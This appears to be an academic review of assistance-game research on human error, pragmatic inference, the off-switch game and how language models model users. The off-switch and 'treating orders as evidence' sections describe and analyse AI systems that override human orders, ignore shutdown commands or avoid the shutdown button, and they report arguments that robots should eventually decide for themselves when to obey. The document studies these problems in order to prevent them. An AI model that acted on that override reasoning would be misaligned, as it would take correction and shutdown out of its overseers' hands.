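$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behavior and the model, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. In simulations and in a test with human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors about the goal.

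This makes it reasonable to keep improving models of people. But a better model only lowers the upper limit on the error, and the error can still rise within that limit. The result is therefore compatible with the kitchen and garden example. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would point to a single goal, but a few ambiguous actions may fit several goals even then.

### How much depends on the person

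An earlier simulation, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), covers more combinations of how the person behaves and what the robot expects, including whether the robot expects the person's choices to be noisy. The person and robot work in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of trials in which they made the right dish.

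| Person's behavior | Pragmatic robot, expects no noise | Pragmatic robot, expects noise | Literal robot, expects no noise | Literal robot, expects noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no noise | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The scores in the table match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The lowest score of a literal robot with a pedagogic person (75.2%) is slightly above the highest score of a pragmatic robot with a literal person (74.3%). But among robots that expected no noise, the literal and pragmatic ones both averaged about 76% over the four kinds of people. The literal robot that expected noise averaged only 66%. It did badly with pedagogic people, presumably because it took some of their signals for mistakes.

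Differences of a few points probably mean nothing. In the third row, the robot with the correct model of the person scored 70% and another robot beat it, which should not be possible. The differences between types of people are much larger. On average across the robots, pedagogic people got the right dish more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were noisy, while noisy literal people got it 41% of the time.

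A pedagogic person sometimes signals a goal by doing nothing. In a version with only a sandwich and a soup, the robot starts by preparing meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting doesn't help make the sandwich, but a pragmatic robot infers that the person wants one, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. This works if everyone knows what waiting means. Real users also pause because they are distracted or can't decide, and a pragmatic robot would still infer that they want a sandwich.

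Malik and colleagues also tried both robots with 12 people in what they call a "very preliminary" study. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Ten of the 12 preferred it. The participants knew which robot expected them to teach, and ten reported a technical background, so the conditions favored the pragmatic robot. Still, the study suggests that a designer can make pragmatic reading safer by telling users how the assistant will interpret their actions.

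A later simulation with language also found that the person's behavior mattered more than the assistant's. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated two speakers who described one of five images by color, shape or both. One chose words for a literal listener, while the other used fewer words, expecting a pragmatic listener who could fill in the gaps. Pragmatic listeners picked the right image slightly more often than literal listeners when the speaker was terse (81.2% against 80.5%), and about equally often when the speaker was explicit (85.6% against 85.5%). The explicit speaker's extra words raised accuracy by four to five points for both kinds of listener, because neither had learned all the words perfectly.

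Pragmatic listening therefore did no worse in this experiment. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's warning about pairing a pragmatic listener with a literal speaker, because the experiment never tested that pairing. Even the explicit speaker chose words with the listener in mind, which makes that speaker pedagogic in the sense used here.

### A ceiling on literal inference

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to Milli and Dragan in 2026, using the toy block game described earlier, in which the person adds one block and then the robot adds another. The "side shape" is the target with both new blocks at the side, and the "mixed shape" is the target with one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns probability $b$ to the side shape.

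A literal person who wants the side shape always places their block at the side. One who wants the mixed shape has two equally good moves and does the same half the time. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot therefore gives the side shape a probability of

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If $b$ is below 1/3, the limit is below 1/2, and the robot builds the mixed shape.

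More generally, suppose the true goal has $k$ equally good moves, the rival goal has $m$, and the person makes a move that is good for both. The probability of the true goal can then rise to at most

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

The limit is higher when the rival goal allows more moves. With $b = 0.2$ and two moves for the rival goal, it is 1/3. With five moves it would be 56%, and the literal robot would build the right shape. A longer task would also help. Even with two moves for the rival goal, each such move by the person would double the odds, so the robot would favor the side shape after three. A literal assistant is therefore most likely to stay wrong when it starts with a strong belief and the person has only one or two chances to correct it.

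### One round of reasoning about each other

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a short calculation that the robot makes before the person moves. It follows the step-by-step reasoning of level-k models. With $b = 0.2$, it works like this:

1. The robot works out how a literal person would act for each goal.
2. It works out how a literal robot would answer each move, allowing for some noise. With a precision of 1, that robot would answer a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time.
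3. For each goal, it works out which move would be best for a person who foresees those answers. Correct blocks earn one point each and wrong ones lose one. For the side shape, a side block is worth 0.68 on average and a top block −0.24. For the mixed shape, a side block is worth 1.32 and a top block 1.76.
4. Each goal now has its own best move, so the robot reads a side block as a request for the side shape and a top block as a request for the mixed shape.

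The robot goes from 20% to certainty after a single block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round gives an optimal joint plan if two conditions hold. First, no move can be the best choice for two different goals. Second, the pair must be able to signal the goal and still earn as much as if the robot had known it from the start. The calculation time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves for each player.

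Many tasks fail the second condition. In the office supplies example, a person who valued staples slightly more than paperclips had to give up a little value to send the clearer message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave tasks where one action suits several goals to future work.

The noise in the second step is essential. If the literal robot never erred, it would build the mixed shape whatever the person did, so someone who wanted the side shape would have no reason to prefer either move. A little noise breaks the tie, but the difference can be tiny. When the literal robot's precision is 10, the two moves differ by only about 0.0025 points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that a perfectly rational person would act on any difference, however small. People in experiments often fail to act on such small differences.

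A real person would therefore need another reason to follow the code. This game provides one, because only the mixed shape has a third block on top, so placing a block there is a natural way to ask for that shape. Other games have no such hint. Fisac and colleagues had already warned that several codes can be equally good in theory. For example, if a person can press a blue or a red button, the robot could fetch the object of the same color or the other color, and either rule works as long as both players use it.

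### How both papers can be right

The same game shows how these results fit with Milli and Dragan's. With $b = 0.2$, the literal robot completes the mixed shape whatever the person does. The pair earns 0 if the person wanted the side shape and 2 if they wanted the mixed one, so the average is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ whether the person is literal or pedagogic.

The pragmatic robot always earns 2 with a pedagogic person. With a literal person who wants the side shape, it also earns 2. Of the literal people who want the mixed shape, half happen to put their block at the side. The robot misreads this as a request for the side shape and earns 0, while with the other half it earns 2. Its average with literal people is therefore $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$.

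| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic person** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| **Literal person** | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds, with a tie in the middle. In this case the pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a pedagogic person and loses 0.4 with a literal one, so it is the better choice only if more than half of people are pedagogic. For any $b$ below 1/3, the literal robot earns $2(1-b)$ with both kinds of people, while the pragmatic robot earns 2 with pedagogic people and $1+b$ with literal ones. The share of pedagogic people must then exceed

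$$\frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

The required share is 14% if $b$ is 0.3, 78% if it is 0.1 and 98% if it is 0.01. If $b$ is above 1/3, the two robots do the same thing.

In one result from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, which starts from $b = 0.01$, a single side block can lead the pragmatic robot to infer that the person wants the side shape. This inference is impressive if the person meant the block as a signal. But if people are literal, 99% of them want the mixed shape, and half of those would get the wrong shape.

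Milli and Dragan measured the share of people who are pedagogic in a different task, but their figures are a rough guide. If 70% of people are pedagogic, as among those asked to teach, the pragmatic robot is better when $b$ is between 0.13 and 1/3. If 10% are, as among those just doing the task, it is better only when $b$ is between 0.31 and 1/3. So an assistant could reasonably read a deliberate demonstration pragmatically and everyday behavior literally.

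If the robot knows the share of pedagogic people, it can also include both types in Bayes' rule. It then treats a side block as a signal once that share reaches the value given by the formula, and it does at least as well as either fixed rule. In Milli and Dragan's test, however, a mixed model of this general kind did not help with real people.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care most about how much control the person has, which averages don't measure. Someone who wants the side shape can do nothing to get it from the literal robot, but they can get either shape from the pragmatic robot with one move. A literal person who gets the wrong shape can correct the mistake by putting the block on top next time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim that this advantage holds "regardless of modeling accuracy" because a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do.

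The claim is convincing for this game, but the person has to discover the code before they can use the control it gives them. The paper's tests were simulations with no human participants. A robot that responds more strongly to deliberate moves also responds more strongly to accidental ones, and the person can try again only if the first mistake can be undone.

### Signals in the confirmation game

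The confirmation game has no signals, because careful and careless requests look the same. Suppose people can now type either a folder's short name or its full path, and that 10% of requests are careless. Pedagogic people type the full path only after checking it, to show that the assistant can go ahead. Literal people use each form half the time, whether or not they have checked.

A literal assistant ignores the form of the request. Since 10% is above the 6.9% threshold, it always asks, and averages 7.9. A pragmatic assistant acts on full paths and asks about short names. With pedagogic people it averages 9.7, because it skips the question exactly when the request is correct. With literal people it averages 7.45, because it acts on half of all requests without knowing anything about them. The pragmatic assistant is better if more than 20% of people are pedagogic.

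If the folder holds the only copy of someone's work, acting on a careless request yields −263. The pragmatic assistant still averages 9.7 with pedagogic people but now averages −4.7 with literal ones, so the required share of pedagogic people rises to 87.5%. The assistant therefore needs to be more certain that a signal was deliberate when misreading it could do more harm.

### Finding out who is signaling

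An assistant that works with the same person repeatedly may be able to learn how to interpret them. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, studied this with a block-building task. Two speakers each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out the color or the number of blocks. Builders naturally assume that the missing detail matches the structure they just built. This assumption is always right for one speaker, but it is right in only four of the 12 cases for the other, who is reliable only about what the instructions literally state.

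People who saw the correct structure after each attempt soon noticed the difference. They became less confident about the second speaker's incomplete instructions but still trusted that speaker's complete ones. In the same study, half of the participants asked at least one question, even though nobody answered. They asked on 37.1% of trials with the less reliable speaker and 27.5% with the other.

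Bila and colleagues then gave the task to language models, with 10 points for a correct structure, −10 for a wrong one and 5 points lost for asking a question. On an incomplete instruction, a builder who asks and then builds correctly scores 5 points. Relying on the usual assumption scores 10 with the first speaker but averages −3.3 with the second, so the best rule is to ask only the second speaker. None of the three models, all released in 2025, came close to following this rule. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked the first speaker 8.5 questions on average and the second 9.5. Yet in a separate test without questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had rated their answers as less certain with the second speaker, so they had detected some of the difference between the speakers but did not use it to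 decide when to ask.

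## When the assistant should follow a person who may be mistaken

An assistant that asks a question still has to decide whether to follow the answer. A person who says no may know something the assistant doesn't, or may have misunderstood. In the confirmation game, a question always exposes the error, but a real person's answer can be wrong. Frequent errors may be a reason to override someone, but the assistant would then be relying on its own model of the person and the goal, which may also be wrong.

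### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, $U$, it doesn't know. It has three options:

- act at once, for a payoff of $U$;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it, for $U$, or switch the robot off, for 0.

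Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the off switch.

Suppose the person knows $U$ and never errs. They allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative, so deferring earns the larger of $U$ and 0 in every case. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The right-hand side is what the robot gets from the better of its other two options. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

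For example, if the action is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25, acting yields $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ on average. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes yields 3 on average, because they stop the action whenever it would do harm.

This works only because the person's decision depends on the value of the action. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch during a good action and a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

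### How often can the person be wrong?

Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

$$3(1-e) - 1.5e = 3 - 4.5e.$$

This is more than 1.5 as long as $e$ is below one third. In general, if $G$ is the expected gain from the good cases and $L$ the expected loss from the bad ones, and acting is better than stopping, the robot should defer when

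$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer errors it can accept.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting yields | Deferring to a perfect person yields | Defer if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

In the last row, the person can't tell the robot anything it doesn't already know, and can only stop a good action by mistake. A robot that is certain should therefore never defer to someone who ever makes mistakes.

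*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how small the advantage of deferring can be. In one example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel for someone and believes the hotel's value to that person is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and deferring to the person yields 40.5. If the person errs more than about 1.2% of the time, booking at once is better. With a range of −40 to 60, booking at once is better only if the error rate is above about 31%. Neth adds that the assistant may mishear a "yes" as a "no", so even a person who never errs can seem to.

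If the person in the example with +4 and −6 instead follows the logit formula, they stop a good action more often than they allow a bad one, because the bad one has more at stake. The robot should defer once their precision exceeds about 0.15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general rule for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, deferring is better than the best alternative by

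$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's approval responds to the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is close to zero, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving. It would be irresponsible, they write, to show the toddler a big red off switch.

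### Wrong stops and wrong approvals

A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake that have different effects. Let $a$ be the share of good actions that the person stops and $b$ the share of bad ones that they allow. In the running example, deferring yields $3(1-a) - 1.5b$. If the person approves everything, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so deferring yields 1.5, the same as acting at once. Apart from the time the question takes, deferring can therefore be worse than acting at once only if the person stops some good actions, however many bad ones they allow.

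Anthropic's figures on permission prompts suggest that real users are closer to this extreme than to random error. Suppose a person stops 3% of good actions and 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Deferring then yields about 1.61 points, only 0.11 more than acting. If the time and attention needed to answer the question are worth more than 0.11 points to the person, the assistant should act.

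However, wrong approvals can do harm later. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* warns that if an assistant believes the person never errs, it will treat a mistaken approval as proof that the action was good and base its next decisions on that false conclusion about the goal.

### What if the assistant's estimates are wrong?

In the example, if a wrong estimate of $e$ leads the robot to the wrong choice, the pair loses 4.5 points times the distance between the true rate and one third. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time but the robot believes the rate is 40%. The robot acts and earns 1.5 points, although deferring would have earned 2.55. If the rate is 40% and the robot believes it is 10%, it defers and earns 1.2 points instead of 1.5. When the person does at least as well as a coin flip, the pair loses at most 0.75 points from needless deference but up to 1.5 from needless overriding.

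This comparison favors deference only because the robot is rightly unsure about the action. If the robot is justifiably 99% sure, it can lose almost 2 points by deferring needlessly, but at most 0.06 by overriding needlessly.

Unjustified confidence is more dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its actions are good but only 25% of them are, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot acts and earns −3.5 on average, when deferring would have earned 0.45. Asking the person doesn't help if the robot still makes the final decision, because a "no" only lowers its confidence from 99% to 92%, and it goes ahead anyway. A second, independent objection would stop it, but if the robot were certain, no number of objections would be enough.

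Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have this effect. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that causes the system to value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than all the other cases together can add. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing if the system treats the command as evidence about what the person wants, because it calculates that both outcomes of the risky action are better than stopping.

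In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the payoff was highest when a robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made the robot defer more but lowered the payoff, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making an assistant as uncertain as possible.

### Treating orders as evidence

One position accepts these risks and treats a person's error rate like any other fact about the world. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue for it using a game in which a person gives an order each round and a robot decides whether to obey. They prove that if the robot has a correct model, it earns at least as much on average by estimating the person's goal from all the orders so far and doing what seems best as it would by always obeying. Always obeying is optimal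 only if the person never errs.

The robot can do better than the person because mistakes in individual orders tend to cancel out over many rounds. Once it has learned the goal, it follows an order only when the order is right. In the long run, it improves most on people who make frequent mistakes, but it learns more slowly from them because each order contains less information about the goal.

Milli and colleagues then look at what happens when the robot's model is wrong. They recommend that it estimate the goal by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the goal that makes the observed orders most probable, without any initial belief. This has two advantages:

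- The robot obeys the first order unless no possible goal could justify it, because the goal that best explains a single order is one for which the order was right.
- The robot acts the same way whatever precision it attributes to a noisy person. A wrong precision multiplies all the estimated rewards by the same factor, so the best action stays the best.

A robot that starts with a belief about the goal lacks the second advantage, because the precision determines how heavily the robot weighs orders against that belief.

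Leaving out something the person cares about is a worse error than including something irrelevant. If a robot's model of what a person wants includes speed and comfort but not noise, an order to take a slower, quieter route looks to the robot like a mistake. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still learned the goal. Designers should therefore err toward including too many considerations.

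Milli and colleagues also propose a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its only evidence of what the person wanted. The answer should almost always be yes. If it isn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With this test, robots with gaps in their models did better, and the other robots did no worse.

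Carey describes an error that the test can't detect. Suppose the person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats both as the same action and always performs the worse one. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now. Their simulated people all follow the logit formula, so the results don't cover people who systematically misunderstand the situation.

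Even a robot with an accurate model may prefer not to ask what the person thinks. Neth notes that the argument for deferring assumes that the robot maximizes its average payoff and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in complex problems, so a robot can't be sure it will update correctly on an answer.

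### Making deference a fixed rule

The opposing position is that the assistant should not calculate whether to obey a shutdown command, because people need the command most when the calculation is wrong. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley's definition of what such a rule must achieve: the assistant shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

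In Carey's example, a system hard-coded to obey the shutdown command makes the game worth playing again. The person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average value of 0.9. But the software around the hard-coded rule still has the wrong goal, so it avoids situations in which the button works whenever it can. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes even a correct system shut down needlessly. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button benefits it even slightly. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system, and for a system with a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't show how to build it.

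More recent proposals build the priority into the assistant's goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate objectives, ranking deference first and task reward last. Their weights are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction isn't enough. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 10, but not eleven such tasks, and an assistant may have any number of tasks to finish. The paper instead proposes a strict order, in which the assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction and uses task value only to break ties.

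Their version assumes that people make mistakes about tasks but not about whether to shut the assistant down. That is optimistic, since people do press "stop" by accident. When stopping is safe, a wrong stop loses only the value of the action, which is 4 points in the running example, but the loss could be far greater if a car stops dead on a motorway. Benavoli and colleagues reply that designers must provide a safe state for the system to fall back on, just as a pilot provides one when the autopilot goes off. Giving the switch to a parent is also a simpler solution to the toddler problem than building a car that judges its passengers.

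A fixed rule is also valuable because the argument for voluntary deference fails easily, even when people make no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an assistant with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown, since the person might stop an action that only the assistant knows is good. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown needlessly.

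Repeated interaction can also lead a robot to ignore a shutdown order. In an example from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot infers that this action is bad but stays on to propose the other, because it could still be useful in the remaining 99 rounds. The essay's remedy is to give the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects a proposal without shutting the robot off.

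A comment on the essay argues that the basic problem is having the wrong model of human error, rather than the error itself. If the assistant knew exactly how a person errs, it could interpret their commands correctly. The fixed rule has the advantage of not requiring the assistant to know the error rate, but it protects people only to the extent that they notice when something is going wrong.

### Options that people can't rank

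Benavoli and colleagues also question whether people err as often as their choices suggest. Someone choosing a hotel may care about both price and quiet but have no fixed amount they would pay for quiet. They never pick a hotel that is worse on both counts. But if an assistant makes them choose between a cheap, noisy hotel and an expensive, quiet one, they may pick the cheap one on six days out of ten and the quiet one on the other four.

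An assistant that assumes a single scale of value will conclude that the person prefers the cheap hotel and makes a mistake 40% of the time. If it is certain of this, it should book the cheap hotel without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices make a rational person seem to make such mistakes, and point out that developers usually collect training data for language models by making people choose between two answers.

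Their remedy is to let people answer that neither option is better. The assistant then learns several scales of value and counts one option as better only if it is better on the scales taken together, for instance by scoring higher on all of them. If the person is rational, the assistant then has no better choice than to defer, even if it is certain of what the person values.

This protects people who are undecided, but not people who make real mistakes. When a person errs, deferring is still the worse option in this model if the assistant is certain. If the assistant is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the case. The assistant also has to tell undecided people from mistaken ones. Someone who chooses a different hotel each day could be weighing price against quiet or clicking carelessly.

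The paper's other results support the original analysis of the off-switch game under more realistic assumptions. The assistant learns from comparisons the person has made, and the person errs because similar options are hard to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues object that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) modeled an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. In their 1,000 simulations, with 30 noisy comparisons each, an assistant that made a single best guess about the person's values never deferred. Three assistants that estimated their own uncertainty, with varying accuracy, all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions, so a rough estimate of uncertainty may be good enough. However, if asking carries any penalty, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes.

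### Advising people who reject good advice

An assistant can often give advice instead of obeying or overriding the person. The person still makes the final decision, but they may reject good suggestions because of a bias. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that works out a user's goal and biases at the same time, while helping with a task new to both the user and the assistant.

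The assistant assumes that the user makes two noisy choices. The user first picks the best action they can think of, then chooses between it and the suggested one, with probabilities given by the logit formula. The formula uses the value the user sees in each action, which depends on their goal and their bias. After each response, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about both. Suppose a user planning a day trip rejects a distant museum. They may dislike museums, or they may be unwilling to change their route much. If they later accept a museum around the corner, the second explanation becomes more likely. The assistant also plans ahead, so it may make a suggestion partly to learn from the response.

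De Peuter and Kaski tested this with simulated users. In the first task, users chose among 100 sights for a day trip, and about half the users refused to consider any sight more than 500 meters from their current route. The researchers compared advice with several forms of automation, in which the assistant learns the goal and then makes the changes itself. From the 18th interaction onwards, advice led to significantly better trips than any form of automation. An assistant that could both advise and make changes did better than automation from the eighth interaction, partly because it could add good sights that a biased user would have rejected. Inferring whether a user had the bias also helped, as assistants that assumed every user had it, or that none did, fell significantly behind after 11 interactions.

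In the second task, users decided how much of three products to make over 50 steps, and they overestimated or underestimated demand to varying degrees.

| Type of help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation after watching the user | 165.6 |
| Automation that returns control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true goal | 187.6 |

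Advice alone was best over the whole task and nearly matched automation with perfect knowledge of the goal. Combining advice with automation was better for users who wanted to make only 19 to 49 decisions themselves. But automation takes away some of the user's control, because they can't stop a change the assistant makes on its own.

De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice works largely because users can ignore bad suggestions, so its value depends on the kind of mistakes people make. The simulated users were stubborn, but they usually recognised bad advice. Someone who approves nearly everything would accept bad advice too, so for them an assistant that advises is little different from one that acts.

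The simulated users also made decisions exactly as the assistant assumed, so it only had to infer each user's goal and bias. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when this model of the user is wrong, and they doubt anyone could build a perfect model of a real person. They also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model could exploit a person's biases to weaken their control.

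## What language-model assistants assume about their users

De Peuter and Kaski built an explicit description of their simulated users' errors into their assistant. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have no such component for a designer to inspect. Their assumptions about users come from training, and researchers have to infer them from the models' behavior.

How a model plays a game is weak evidence of what it expects other players to do. A model that guesses close to zero in the two-thirds game may expect the others to reason deeply, or it may be repeating a textbook answer. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) describes earlier work by de Fortuny and Cappelli that separates what a model expects an opponent to do, whether it finds the best reply when it knows how the opponent reasons, and what it chooses when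 left to decide for itself. An assistant needs to get both the expectation and the reply right.

### Guessing against people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the guessing game, taken from published experiments, 50 times each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each prompt described the opponents. The table shows three of these versions, each with 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the average.

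| Opponents | People's average | Two-thirds of that | Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In the repeat of Nagel's experiment (first row), every model guessed far lower than people did. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, summarises the results as about 18 for the models against 37 for people, but the five model averages in the table range from 2.8 to 22.2, with a mean of 15.6.

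A guess lower than people's can still be more accurate. Against Nagel's students, a guess of about 24 would have won, and the two GPT models came much closer to it than the average student did. Only Llama's guess makes sense solely against opponents who reason many steps ahead. Against the economics students, four of the five models guessed too high, which would suit opponents who reason less than those students did. These results don't show that the models generally overestimate how far ahead people reason.

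The prompt also makes the guesses hard to interpret. It told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the model may have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. In the first row, a model imitating a student should have guessed about 37, and a model playing well against students should have guessed about 24. All five guesses were too low by either standard.

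Descriptions of the opponents had a large effect. Gemini's average guess was 0.4 against people who score well on a test of trick questions and 24.9 against people who score badly. GPT-4o mini's average rose only from 19.4 to 23.9. Its average against the undergraduates rose from 22.2 to 33.5 when Alekseenko and colleagues merely rephrased the first prompt with synonyms.

With only two players, zero is the right guess whatever the opponent does, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. This reasoning was missing from all the models' explanations, and against first-year students their average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. The models failed to find the best reply, and their guesses don't show what they expect of students.

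*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) isolated the expectation better by changing only the opponent. In October 2025, Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same game against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you", with 50 trials of each. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a median guess of 50 against every opponent.

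A model could learn from ordinary text that people choose higher numbers in this game and that computers are supposed to be rational, so the difference can be explained without the self-awareness that Kim infers from it. The result still shows that these models expect people to reason less deeply than machines. A guess of 20 is the best reply to an average of 30, and 30 is within the range of averages for the human groups in the table.

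Even a correct estimate of the average guess doesn't show how users differ, which is what an assistant most needs to know. A model that expects an average of 30 would make the same guess whether it thinks that everyone guesses 30 or that a fifth of people guess at random, averaging 50, and the rest guess about 25. In the confirmation game, where level-0 users are careless half the time, the second belief implies that 10% of requests are careless, so the assistant should ask. The first belief gives no reason to expect any carelessness.

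In strategic games that involve choosing a number, people choose lower numbers against language models than against other people, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). People with strong strategic reasoning were more likely to make this adjustment. Some users may therefore rely on an assistant to catch their errors, while others may treat it like another person.

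### Predicting what people will choose

The most direct evidence of what models assume about people comes from asking the models to predict what people will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for sure or an even chance of $10, and asked five models which gamble a person would pick. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout.

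| Model | Reasoned first? | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the choices that gave the highest average payout. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they mostly calculated which gamble was better and predicted that people would take it. Without that step, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Opus, reasoned first, their predictions also matched the highest average payout more closely than people's choices did.

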